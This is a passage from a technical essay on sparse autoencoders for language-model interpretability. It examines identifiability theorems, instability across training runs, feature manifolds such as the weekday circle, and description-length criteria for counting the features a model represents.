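| Hillar and Sommer, *k* + 1 random points per combination | (*k* + 1) C(*d*, *k*) | 2,240 | about 10¹⁸² |

These amounts are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Song and colleagues trained their synthetic SAEs with *d* = 16 and *k* = 3 on 50,000 data points, about a nineteenth of the bound they quote. The TopK SAEs still came close to the true directions, with an average cosine of 0.97. The bound for random data helps explain this. It requires only four data points for each combination of three entries, and the 560 combinations had about 89 each on average. A shortage of data is therefore an unlikely reason for the score stopping at 0.97.

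No training run could use as much data as the bounds in the last column require. Gerasimov and colleagues' longest run used 10 billion (10¹⁰) tokens, so almost none of the possible combinations of 64 latents occurred. The bounds are so large mainly because the proof allows a competing dictionary to use any combination of its entries for any data point. Garfinkle and Hillar note that a practical amount of data is enough if the competing codes use relatively few combinations. In their small simulated examples, the probability of success approached one with a small fraction of the data needed for the guarantee.

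The requirement is also much smaller if the dictionary has no more entries than the space has dimensions. For that case, Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, prove that well-spread, noiseless data suffice if the number of points is of the order of

$$\frac{d^3}{(d-k)^2}$$

With *d* = 768 and *k* = 64, this is about 900 times a constant. If the share of zeros in each code stays fixed as the dictionary grows, the requirement grows only in proportion to *d*. However, only the smallest of Leask and colleagues' eight GPT-2 SAEs has as few latents as dimensions.

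Cohen and Gillis also show that uniqueness depends on the arrangement of the data as well as the amount. With three entries in three dimensions again, and two active at a time, nine points with three on each plane can have two valid decompositions, although random data would almost never be arranged this way. If four points lie on one plane, three on another and two on the last, there is only one valid decomposition. Any other plane crosses the four-point plane along a line, so it contains at most one of the four points, and three such planes can't cover all four. Every valid dictionary must therefore include the four-point plane. The same argument then fixes the plane with three points, and the last two points fix the third plane.

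### Is the number of entries an assumption or a result?

Hillar and Sommer compare only dictionaries of the same size, so they assume the value of *d*. Garfinkle and Hillar let the competing dictionary have a different number of entries, *d′*, and prove that under their conditions *d′* can't be smaller than *d*. The true number, *d*, is therefore the smallest number of entries that can reconstruct the data accurately enough with *k*-sparse codes.

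This result does establish a count, but the count depends on *k*. Suppose every data point lies along one of the three directions for "blue", "square" and "blue square". With *k* = 1, the smallest dictionary that reconstructs the data has three entries. With *k* = 2, "blue" and "square" are enough to reconstruct the same data, so the smallest dictionary has two.

If the competing dictionary is too large, it may contain only some of the true entries. Let *r* be the number of combinations in the data that include any given entry, assumed equal for all entries. Garfinkle and Hillar guarantee that the larger dictionary contains close matches for at least

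$$d - (r-1)(d'-d)$$

of the true entries, as long as this number is positive. In the grid example, *d* is 9 and *r* is 2. A dictionary of 10 entries must contain at least 8 of the true ones, a dictionary of 12 at least 6, and a dictionary of 17 at least 1. At 18 the guarantee runs out. Even where it holds, it doesn't tell us which of the entries are the true ones.

When more than one entry can be active, an entry has to appear in at least two combinations before we can identify it from the data. So *r* is at least 2, and the guarantee never covers a dictionary twice the true size or larger. Each of Leask and colleagues' eight dictionaries is twice as large as the one before it, so at most one could be large enough to hold all the true entries and still fall within the guarantee.

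Large dictionaries can miss every true entry. If the strengths of the three colours and three shapes in the earlier example vary independently, each of the nine pairs fills part of a plane, so a single "blue square" latent can no longer reconstruct every blue square. We can instead give each plane two latents of its own, tilted slightly away from the colour and the shape. The resulting 18 latents reconstruct everything exactly with two active at a time, just as the six true ones do, but none of them is a colour or a shape.

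### Language-model activations

The theorems assume that a sparse dictionary generated the data with at most a small error, but for language models the error is not small. Gerasimov and colleagues' main TopK SAE left about 11% of the variance unexplained with 64 latents active. If those latents contributed equally and in perpendicular directions, each would explain about 1.4% of the variance. The unexplained variance is about eight times that, so it could contain several features that the dictionary lacks.

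Nobody knows *k* for a language model either, and it probably varies from token to token. Garfinkle and Hillar partly address this with a second theorem, about solutions that minimise the total number of active entries across all the data instead of keeping each point within a fixed limit. But the amount of data the theorem requires still depends on the largest number of entries that are truly active at once.

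A more basic assumption fails when one feature implies another. If a child feature never appears without its parent, the data never isolate the child. We can then replace the child's direction *c* with (*p* + *c*)/√2, where *p* is the parent's direction, and reconstruct the same activations with no more active entries. Absorption arises from this ambiguity. Both dictionaries have the same number of entries, so in this case the theorems' guarantee of which entries are right fails before their guarantee of how many there are.

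Even when only one dictionary fits the data, training may not find it. Hillar and Sommer leave open when a learning method converges to the right answer, because the loss is not *convex*. With a convex loss, averaging two equally good solutions never gives a worse one, so training can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. An SAE's loss isn't convex, because swapping the latents (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives an equally good dictionary, but averaging the two dictionaries gives two copies of (0.5, 0.5), which can't reconstruct either direction. Reordering the latents is harmless, but a non-convex loss can also have local optima with latents that differ in more than their order.

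Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards the conditions of the uniqueness theorem. Their argument relies on a *round-trip property*, meaning that decoding any *k*-sparse code and encoding the result returns the same code. This property implies the spark condition, but accurate reconstruction doesn't imply the round-trip property. In the opening example, an encoder that turns (2, 1) into the code (2, 1, 0) reconstructs the activation perfectly. But the code (1, 0, √2) also decodes to (2, 1), so encoding the result gives (2, 1, 0) and doesn't get back the original code.

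The encoder is a further obstacle because it tries to find the best *k*-sparse code in a single step, which is hard even when the dictionary is known. To measure how much this matters, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time, and trained SAEs of matching size from different seeds. They compared the SAEs' encoders with *orthogonal matching pursuit*, a slower method that picks one latent at a time and refits the values after each choice.

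In this synthetic setting, two runs of one design agreed on about 26 of the 40 active latents when they used their own encoders, and on about 38 when they used the slower method with the same dictionaries. The encoders therefore caused most of the disagreement about which latents were active. On real activations, the slower method gave less agreement than the encoders did, so a poor encoder can't be the whole explanation there.

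### Agreement between runs and a true dictionary

Nelson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identifiability. An SAE is *statistically identifiable* if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. It is *structurally identifiable* if training recovers the concepts that actually generated the data. We can test statistical identifiability by training again, but we can't test structural identifiability on a language model because nobody has a list of its true concepts.

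Agreement between runs is not enough to show how many things a model represents. For example, *principal component analysis*, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, returns the same directions every time for typical data. Applied to GPT-2 small, it would return 768 directions because the activations have 768 dimensions, which is no evidence that the model represents 768 things.

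Even SAEs with the same dictionary can produce different codes for the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. Their construction resembles the opening example. It uses two pairs of directions in one plane, and either pair can reconstruct any point in that plane. They built the dictionary for the proof and the proof doesn't show that training produces dictionaries like it, so the paper doesn't show theoretically, as it claims to, that SAEs are highly unstable.

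They also prove a positive result. It relies on an *approximate restricted isometry property*, which requires that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for some δ below 1. The spark condition requires only that a nonzero combination of up to 2*k* directions never cancels to zero. This property requires that it never comes close to cancelling. But the requirement covers only latents that are active on one or the other of two actual inputs, so a dictionary can meet it without passing a test on every conceivable combination.

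If two SAEs of the same size have this property and accurately reconstruct almost every activation in sufficiently varied data, their dictionaries and codes must nearly match. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. When Nelson and colleagues later formalised the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, they found that their assumption about varied data was too weak and had to replace it.

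The theorem requires that, for each latent, there are two inputs that share that active latent and no other. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires only that no other latent appear in every combination that contains the given one. A child feature that always appears with its parent fails both conditions. The accuracy requirement is also far from being met. By a rough calculation from the error bound, with *k* = 40 the error would have to stay below about 1/150 of the activation's length, even for an ideal dictionary. The ordinary TopK SAE trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1, which is an error of about 0.4 of the activation's length.

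The proposed SAEs differ from the TopK design in up to three ways. *AbsTopK* keeps the *k* values largest in magnitude, so latents can be negative. The *iSAE* adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the isometry property. The *iSAE-ME* also replaces the encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. All the SAEs had 4,096 latents with 40 active. In the table, "cosine" is the average similarity between matched latents from different seeds, and "overlap" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

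| Design | Synthetic: error | Cosine | Overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Cosine | Overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the synthetic data, the iSAE-ME reconstructs almost perfectly and produces almost the same result every time, as the theory predicts. The comparison disadvantages the TopK SAE because the true strengths were negative as often as positive. A TopK latent can't take negative values, so the SAE would need two latents for each true direction, but it had only one.

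On Pythia-160M, neither proposed design achieves both the lower error and the better stability claimed in the paper's abstract. The iSAE is more stable than TopK but has a slightly higher error. The iSAE-ME has the lowest error but is the least stable. AbsTopK, without either of the other changes, gives the most agreement between runs. Even so, its overlap of 0.631 means that two runs agree on only about 31 of the 40 latents active on a typical token, compared with about 23 for TopK. On DINOv2, an image model, the iSAE is again more stable than TopK but has a higher error, while the iSAE-ME has a lower error but is less stable.

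Nelson and colleagues suspect that the main remaining obstacle for the iSAE-ME is training rather than encoder design, though they say that 4,096 latents may also be too few for these activations. The four designs differed in stability, but their latents picked out known concepts about equally well, with all four scoring between 0.906 and 0.909 on a standard test.

Allowing negative values also changes what counts as one entry. TopK dictionaries often contain pairs of latents pointing in nearly opposite directions, and AbsTopK can replace each pair with a single latent. In the uniqueness theorems, a direction and its opposite also count as the same entry, because entries are determined only up to a nonzero factor, which may be negative. If "hot" and "cold" lie in opposite directions, they are two entries in a TopK dictionary but one in the dictionaries the theorems cover.

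## Are the things to be counted discrete?

The uniqueness theorems assume that a finite list of directions generated the activations. A list suits properties that are either present or absent, such as "this text is in French". Temperature and colour vary by degrees, and a network might represent them along a *manifold*, such as a curve or surface, on which nearby points stand for similar values. An SAE can use many latents for one manifold, and it isn't obvious whether to count the latents, the quantity they represent or the values that quantity can take.

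### Circles, lines and sheets

The best-known example is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents by the similarity of their directions and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small and in Mistral 7B, a larger open model, the seven days lay around a circle in calendar order in the activations rebuilt from one group, and the months did the same in those from another. When the researchers altered these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the effects indicated that the models use them to do arithmetic with days and months.

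Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for more such shapes at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model about 900 prompts containing a colour's hexadecimal code, 150 containing a temperature in Fahrenheit and 420 combining a time with a weekday. They plotted the activations along the few directions in which they varied most. The temperatures formed a line and the days a circle. The colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around it and lightness also varying.

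They then tested whether moving along these shapes changes what the model writes. For temperature, they sorted the activations into bins, averaged each bin, and marked several points on the straight line between neighbouring averages. They shifted one prompt's activation to each point in turn and measured the probability of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" after ", which is". The probabilities changed smoothly from one word to the next, both for temperature and for days.

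This shows that the model uses the position along the shape, but not that every position stands for a value. Suppose a model has one state for Wednesday and another for Thursday, with nothing meaningful between them. An activation halfway between the two could still make both words about equally likely, so the probabilities would change smoothly even though there are only two states.

### Seven days or one ring?

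In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the weekday circle has meaningful states between the days. In Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations of the seven days and moved the activation around it in equal steps. When they steered at layer 2, the response of the later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days. When they steered at layer 28 of 32, the model's output changed more smoothly. They expect late layers to represent the coming output more than the day itself, which would make the smooth steering at layer 19 weaker evidence of a continuous ring.

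The researchers also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects the activation at layer 28. Earlier work had found that this sensitivity is low around activations that a model normally produces. Sensitivity had seven low points around the ring, one at each day of the week, and these extended inwards and outwards like spokes. The pattern weakened but didn't disappear when the researchers excluded weekday words from the output. It also appeared in Mistral 7B, but in GPT-2 XL it was clear mainly for changes along the ring.

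The gaps between days on the ring do not seem to represent the time of day. If they did, late Tuesday would lie close to Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had reported shifts of this kind, and Gupta and colleagues found them too, but the largest was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Of the variation with clock time, 99.8% lay outside the plane of the ring. Moving the activation along the ring hardly changed the hour that the model predicted, but moving it along the off-ring part of the time-of-day shift changed the prediction by one or two hours.

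Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps either. When a sentence left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activation mostly moved along a spoke, not from one day towards the other. In ordinary web text, activations on the weekday words themselves formed seven clusters, but this is weaker evidence because there are only seven such words.

The weekday circle therefore seems to hold seven discrete states arranged in a circle. One could count it as one ring, two dimensions or seven states, but on this evidence seven is the best count of its contents. Temperature may be different because it has no short list of names, but Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays.

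### How an SAE covers a circle

Suppose a feature is continuous and its values lie on a circle of radius 1. Latents can't take negative values, so two of them can reconstruct only points in the wedge between their directions. Three latents with directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, with at most two active at a time.

An SAE could also give each part of the circle its own latent. If *n* latents are evenly spaced and only the nearest one fires, the hardest point to reconstruct lies halfway between two of them, at an angle of π/*n* from each. The best a latent can do there leaves a squared error of

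$$\sin^2(\pi/n)$$

This is about 0.19 for 7 latents and 0.01 for 30. If the two nearest latents fire together instead, the reconstruction is exact and their values sum to (*n*/π) tan(π/*n*) on average. This sum determines the L1 penalty.

| Latents on the circle | Worst squared error, one active | Average squared error, one active | Average L1 sum, two active and no error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.65 |
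| 7 | 0.19 | 0.064 | 1.07 |
| 14 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 1.02 |
| 30 | 0.011 | 0.0036 | 1.004 |
| 60 | 0.003 | 0.0009 | 1.001 |

Every extra latent lowers all three numbers. The reductions shrink but never reach zero, so the loss alone doesn't determine when to stop adding latents. A TopK SAE that can use two active latents for the circle gains nothing from having more than three latents in total. But in a real activation, representing the circle with only one active latent frees the other to represent another feature.

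Bhalla and colleagues name these solutions. An SAE *captures* a manifold if one fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it to within a chosen error. The group can have at most as many latents as the smallest flat space containing the manifold has dimensions, which is two for a circle. Two non-negative latents are enough for a circle only if the decoder offset places the whole circle in the wedge between their directions. An SAE *tiles* a manifold if different latents respond to different parts of it.

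Tiling has two forms. In *shattering*, the latents divide the manifold between them, so they hardly ever fire together. In *dilution*, several latents fire at each point, and the groups that fire at neighboring points overlap. The SAE therefore uses far more latents than it needs, and no small group of them captures the whole shape.

To see when each solution appears, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. The manifolds came in eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each activation was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on these activations, varying *k* from 3 to 25. At low *k*, unrelated groups of latents shared each manifold. At intermediate *k*, a compact group captured it, and at high *k*, the SAEs diluted it.

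The researchers report the best capture near *k* = 4, which is hard to explain because four of these manifolds together span about ten dimensions on average. A separate analysis of which latents fire together separated the manifolds most cleanly at a *k* of about 8 to 16, which fits the ten dimensions better. The manifolds were the same throughout, and the number of latents per manifold changed because the researchers changed *k*.

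For the real model, they trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They added latents one at a time to see how many it took to reconstruct each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving even when the number of latents was well above the manifold's number of dimensions, so they conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

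For example, most of the SAEs had some latents that respond to the last digit of a year, and so fire every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. These SAEs describe a year in two parts, much as separate latents for colour and shape describe a blue square. Counting the latents would not show how many years there are, or that the years lie on a single curve.

### When tiles crowd out rarer features

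If tiling always lowers the loss, an SAE might spend most of a larger dictionary on a few common manifolds. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out when this would happen. Their model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Training then amounts to dividing *N* latents among the features so as to minimise

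$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where *pᵢ* is how often feature *i* occurs, *nᵢ* is the number of latents it gets, and *Lᵢ* is the loss on it with that many latents. A feature that is simply present or absent needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. If all features were like this, an SAE with *N* latents would learn the *N* most common ones.

A sparse autoencoder can keep adding latents to a manifold. Suppose the circle in the table occurs in a tenth of all activations and already has 30 latents, one of which fires at a time. Another latent lowers the average squared error on the circle by about 0.00023, and so lowers the overall loss by about 0.000023. A latent for an undiscovered on-or-off feature of length 1 lowers the loss by slightly less than the feature's frequency. The 31st latent on the circle therefore lowers the loss more than a latent for any such feature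 that occurs less than about once in 43,000 activations.

Michaud and colleagues then assume that the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature falls in proportion to *i* to the power −(1 + α), and that the loss on each feature falls in proportion to *n* to the power −β. If β is larger than α, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to the dictionary size. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

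$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. About 97 million latents went to the manifold. The dictionary size would overstate the number of features found by a factor of more than 30, and the dictionary would still lack the rarer features.

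Simple circles probably wouldn't cause this. In the table, the average error on a circle falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*², so β is about 2. Higher-dimensional surfaces need many more tiles to halve the distance between neighbours. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on artificial spheres in six to eight dimensions.

The value of α is less clear. When the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs are ranked by how often they fire, frequency falls with rank as a power law, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. From these, the paper estimates that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But under the paper's own definition the exponent is 1 + α, so these measurements would make α negative and suggest that larger dictionaries keep finding new features. The estimate also assumes that each latent matches one feature, which would be false if several latents tiled a single feature.

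Michaud and colleagues say they can't tell whether real SAEs waste latents in this way. Their strongest evidence against it comes from SAEs trained on artificial manifolds where the distance from the centre varies, as it would if a feature could be weak or strong. Extra latents stopped helping these SAEs once there were about two per dimension, or about four for a circle, which spans two dimensions.

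The encoder probably explains this limit. If every point is equally far from the centre, a latent with a high firing threshold fires only on a narrow arc. If the distance varies, a latent with the same threshold fires on a wide arc of the distant points and on none of the points near the centre. An ideal encoder could still use more tiles to lower the loss, because the savings in the table only scale with the size of the circle. The number four would then reflect what this kind of encoder can detect, not a division of the circle into four parts.

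Dense tiling should also produce many latents that point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma Scope. In some of its SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours never fired. SAEs trained on an image model had many more close neighbours, though some may be duplicates. The check gives good evidence against dense tiling of curves in Gemma Scope, but it would miss an SAE that put ten latents on every circle. Evenly spaced latents on a circle have neighbours at a cosine above 0.97 only if there are at least 26 of them.

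### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

Continuous features could also explain why SAEs with different seeds disagree. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a manifold allows many equally good tilings, so each run may learn a different one. They found weak agreement between SAEs' decoder directions but strong agreement in how the SAEs' latents respond to points on one manifold. They conclude that SAEs preserve the manifolds but not the latents. However, as they also say, any SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve the activations' geometry, so the strong agreement doesn't show that manifolds are the network's units.

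Rotating the tiles around a circle can't explain most of the failed matches either. With four evenly spaced latents in a plane, every direction in that plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which is a cosine of at least 0.71. Two tilings of the same circle, each with at least four evenly spaced latents, would therefore match at the usual cutoff of 0.7 however they were rotated. Tilings of a subspace with many dimensions can differ much more.

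Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such a subspace in their 96 GPT-2 SAEs. They measured how many dimensions a set of decoder directions fills by its *effective rank*:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Bigr)$$

Here *q₁*, *q₂* and so on are the singular values of the matrix of directions, divided by their sum so that they add up to 1. Each is the share of the directions' spread that lies along one of a set of perpendicular axes. If the spread is divided equally between two axes, the effective rank is 2. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 1.4.

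In sets of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of about 500 and stable latents about 620, out of 768 dimensions. Unstable latents also occupy a similar region across seeds. Their main axes in one run accounted for nearly as much of their spread in another run as that run's own axes did. A simple classifier trained on one SAE to recognise unstable latents by their direction worked almost as well on the others.

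The unstable latents therefore lie in the same subspace across runs, even though their individual directions differ. But that subspace has 500 dimensions, about two thirds of the whole space and far more than a circle or a sheet has. The result narrows down where the runs differ but doesn't identify a particular manifold that explains the differences.

To test whether a shared subspace is enough to produce unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, and they trained TopK SAEs on these activations with several seeds. The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs and matched the true features poorly. As a group, though,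 these latents occupied a much more similar subspace from run to run than chance would produce.

The spark condition fails here because, when two of the 20 features are active, other pairs in the plane can produce the same sum. The low match rate also suggests that the latents lay partly outside the plane. If the researchers used their usual cutoff of 0.7, four well-spread latents inside the plane would have matched nearly every time.

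The 20 features were still in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations for which only one unstable latent fired, subtracted the stable latents' contributions, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's latents were. However, anyone using this method must specify the number of features in advance, which is the number in question. Retraining the encoder while keeping the improved directions didn't improve the reconstruction.

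Counting what recurs across runs would give 81 units here (80 directions and one plane), although there are 100 features by construction. A reproducible subspace may contain many discrete features that an SAE can't separate, a single continuous feature, or a mixture of both.

Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspace as one mechanism that can produce unstable latents, and say they haven't shown that it produces all the unstable latents in real models. Which latents count as unstable depends on the cosine cutoff and on how rarely a latent has to reappear to qualify, although the overall pattern held when they varied both.

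### Counting manifolds instead of latents

If latents are only pieces of manifolds, one could group them and count the groups. Engels and colleagues propose a rule for when a group counts as a single feature. They call a feature with several dimensions *irreducible* if no rotation splits it into two parts that vary independently, or into two parts that never occur together. They suggest latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts, and dog breeds as an example of parts that never occur together.

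Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two scores. One measures how much information two parts of a feature still share when the feature is split to make them as independent as possible. The other measures how many of the feature's values fall, along some direction, in a narrow band around zero, whose width someone has to choose. The weekday circle scores as less reducible than typical groups of latents. To turn the scores into a count, one would also have to decide how reducible a group may be before it counts as two features.

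The scores depend on the text as well as the network. In a set of random colour codes, hue and lightness could be independent, and the colour surface might count as two features. In ordinary text, yellow things may tend to be lighter than blue things, so the same surface in the same network could count as one.

Finding the groups requires a cutoff too. In the simplest version of their method, Engels and colleagues link two latents if their cosine exceeds a threshold and treat each connected set as a group. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and seven latents are evenly spaced around a circle. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.62, so the method finds seven groups. With eight evenly spaced latents, the cosine rises to 0.71 and the method finds only one group.

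Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they fire instead. They fit a statistical model that gives each pair of latents a *coupling*, which is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. In a comparison on three manifolds with three latents each, couplings separated the groups more clearly than cosines did.

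The method works best when an SAE captures or shatters a manifold, because the couplings within a group then mostly have the same sign. Dilution mixes the signs, and Bhalla and colleagues say that the groups are then no longer well defined. They find that real SAEs dilute manifolds, so the number of groups is least reliable for real SAEs. The distinction between dilution and the other two cases also depends on a threshold for how uniform the signs must be.

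Counting dimensions doesn't avoid these choices. Bhalla and colleagues kept enough directions to explain 90% of the variance when they steered along each manifold, and a higher threshold could have kept more. Effective rank needs no threshold, but it usually isn't a whole number. Bhalla and colleagues also warn that the term "manifold" is partly a convention and partly a hope, because nobody has shown that the shapes in real activations meet the mathematical definition.

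Even if researchers agreed on a list of manifolds, counting them would not give the number of content-bearing states. The weekday ring is one manifold, but it appears to hold seven states. The temperature line is also one manifold, and the 150 temperatures on it came from the prompts. If the line is continuous, the number of temperatures it represents depends on how far apart two temperatures must be to count as distinct.

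## Can a statistical criterion pick out the right dictionary?

The principle of *minimum description length* selects the description of the data that takes the fewest bits to write down, including the bits needed to specify the description's vocabulary. This makes the choice of how finely to divide a continuous quantity part of the calculation.

Description length is the number of bits needed to send a set of activations to someone who has no copy of them. With a sparse dictionary, the message consists of the dictionary, a code for each activation (which latents are active, and how strongly), and enough corrections to bring every reconstruction within an agreed tolerance. An SAE's loss doesn't include the size of the dictionary, so it can be lower for a dictionary of nine coloured shapes than for one of three colours and three shapes. The description length is shorter for the second dictionary,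 because it has three fewer entries to send and, if all nine combinations are equally common, identifying one takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, with either dictionary.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed judging SAEs this way in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). On images of handwritten digits, they found that latents for line segments scored better on this criterion than latents for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

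The preferred dictionary still depends on the tolerance. Suppose a network represents light blue, dark blue, light green and dark green equally often and at the same strength. The two shades of each colour lie 0.2 to either side of that colour's average, along a direction that is the same for both colours. Each dictionary entry takes 100 bits to send. The first dictionary has two latents, one for blue and one for green. The second also has a lightness latent, which the decoder can add or subtract. The third has one latent for each of the four shades.

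At a tolerance of 0.5, the shade doesn't matter, so one bit per activation is enough with any dictionary. At 0.05, the two larger dictionaries need two bits. The smallest needs one bit for the colour and two for a correction, because the range from −0.2 to 0.2 contains four intervals of width 0.1. These are the total lengths in bits.

| Activations | Tolerance | Blue, green | Blue, green, lightness | Four shades |
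|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 3,200 | 2,300 | 2,400 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 350 | 400 | 500 |

Tightening the tolerance changes the best dictionary from two latents to three. With only 50 activations to send, two are best again, because the third entry takes more bits to send than it saves. The best size also depends on the coding scheme. If the sender and receiver had agreed beforehand that every correction is either +0.2 or −0.2, each correction would take one bit, and the dictionary of two would have the lowest total in the middle row, at 2,200 bits.

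At realistic sizes, the amount of data has a large effect on which dictionary is best. A decoder direction for GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, or about 12,300 bits at 16 bits each. A latent that fires on one token in a million fires 10,000 times in 10 billion tokens, so including it shortens the total description if it saves a little over one bit each time. In 10 million tokens it fires ten times and would have to save more than 1,200 bits each time. The best dictionary therefore tends to grow with the amount of text, although the network stays the same. One could set the tolerance by measuring how much error it takes to change the network's output, but the criterion would then no longer be purely statistical.

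Entropy gives a count without a tolerance. If *sᵢ* is latent *i*'s share of the total activation over some text, the effective number of latents is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i s_i \log s_i\Bigr)$$

This is the formula for effective rank, applied to how much each latent is used instead of how spread out the latents' directions are. Four latents with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as about 2.6 latents. Dead latents have a share of zero, so adding them to a dictionary doesn't raise the count.

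*Superposition as Lossy Compression* counts features with an entropy formula that measures how evenly an SAE uses its dictionary. In small networks, its totals levelled off only at a suitable penalty. The formula takes the dictionary as given, so for the nine coloured shapes it returns 6 with one dictionary and 9 with the other.

### Counting only what recurs

Neither measure requires that a second training run find the same latents. One could instead count only the latents that recur across runs, and there is good evidence that these matter more to the model's output. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen stable (recurring) latents in a GPT-2 SAE and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to make up for how rarely those fire. Switching off the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more.

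Their experiment with latents pooled from up to 96 SAEs suggests the same conclusion. They built three dictionaries of the same size: one from the most frequently recurring latents, one from the least frequently recurring, and one from a random sample of the pool. They then trained each one on about 2 million more tokens, compared with a billion for an ordinary SAE.

The random sample explained only slightly less variance than the first dictionary, but the dictionary of rarely recurring latents did worse than an SAE trained just as briefly from random weights. On benchmark tests, the first dictionary did slightly better than an ordinary SAE at detecting concepts with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and at automatic interpretability (0.850 against 0.818). It did slightly worse on two tests that switch latents off.

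Recurrence is therefore a sensible way to rank latents, but getting a count from the ranking requires a cutoff. The average reappearance probability of about 0.75 partly avoids this problem. It implies that about 12,300 of one run's 16,384 latents should reappear in another, without a rule for how often a latent must recur. The estimate still depends on the cosine cutoff used to decide what counts as a recurrence.

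When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cutoff, the stable share of latents fell and the unstable share rose for every type of SAE they compared. The types kept their order, so the cutoff affects the total more than the comparison between types. The total also varies with the type of SAE, from about 8,200 to 13,300 stable latents at one layer of GPT-2 with a cutoff of 0.7.

Agreeing on one cutoff would not remove the arbitrariness, because the angles depend on how we write the network's parameters. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* that we can stretch the vector that a model's output matrix multiplies and undo the stretch in the matrix, without changing any prediction. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. Stretching the second coordinate threefold turns (1, 1) into (1, 3) and lowers the cosine to 0.32, so under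 any cutoff between those values, a match becomes a mismatch.

The argument is weaker for earlier layers than they suggest, because most language models rescale each activation according to its size before passing it to a layer, and stretching one coordinate changes that rescaling. Their remedy is to measure angles after a transformation that makes activations vary about equally in all directions. They estimate this transformation from 100,000 activations on Wikipedia text, so a different choice of text could give different angles.

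### Labels on a random network

Another proposal is to prefer the dictionary whose latents people can understand. The usual test, like the one Paulo and Belrose applied, is whether a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent fires. A good score seems to show that the latent stands for something.

Gerasimov and colleagues report that Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs can pass this kind of test on transformers with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing from text, so the SAE's latents can't be units that the network learned. SAEs probably pass because even a random network gives different words different activations. A latent that fires on one region of activation space can then pick out a recognisable group of texts, and its description captures a regularity in the text rather than something the network has learned.

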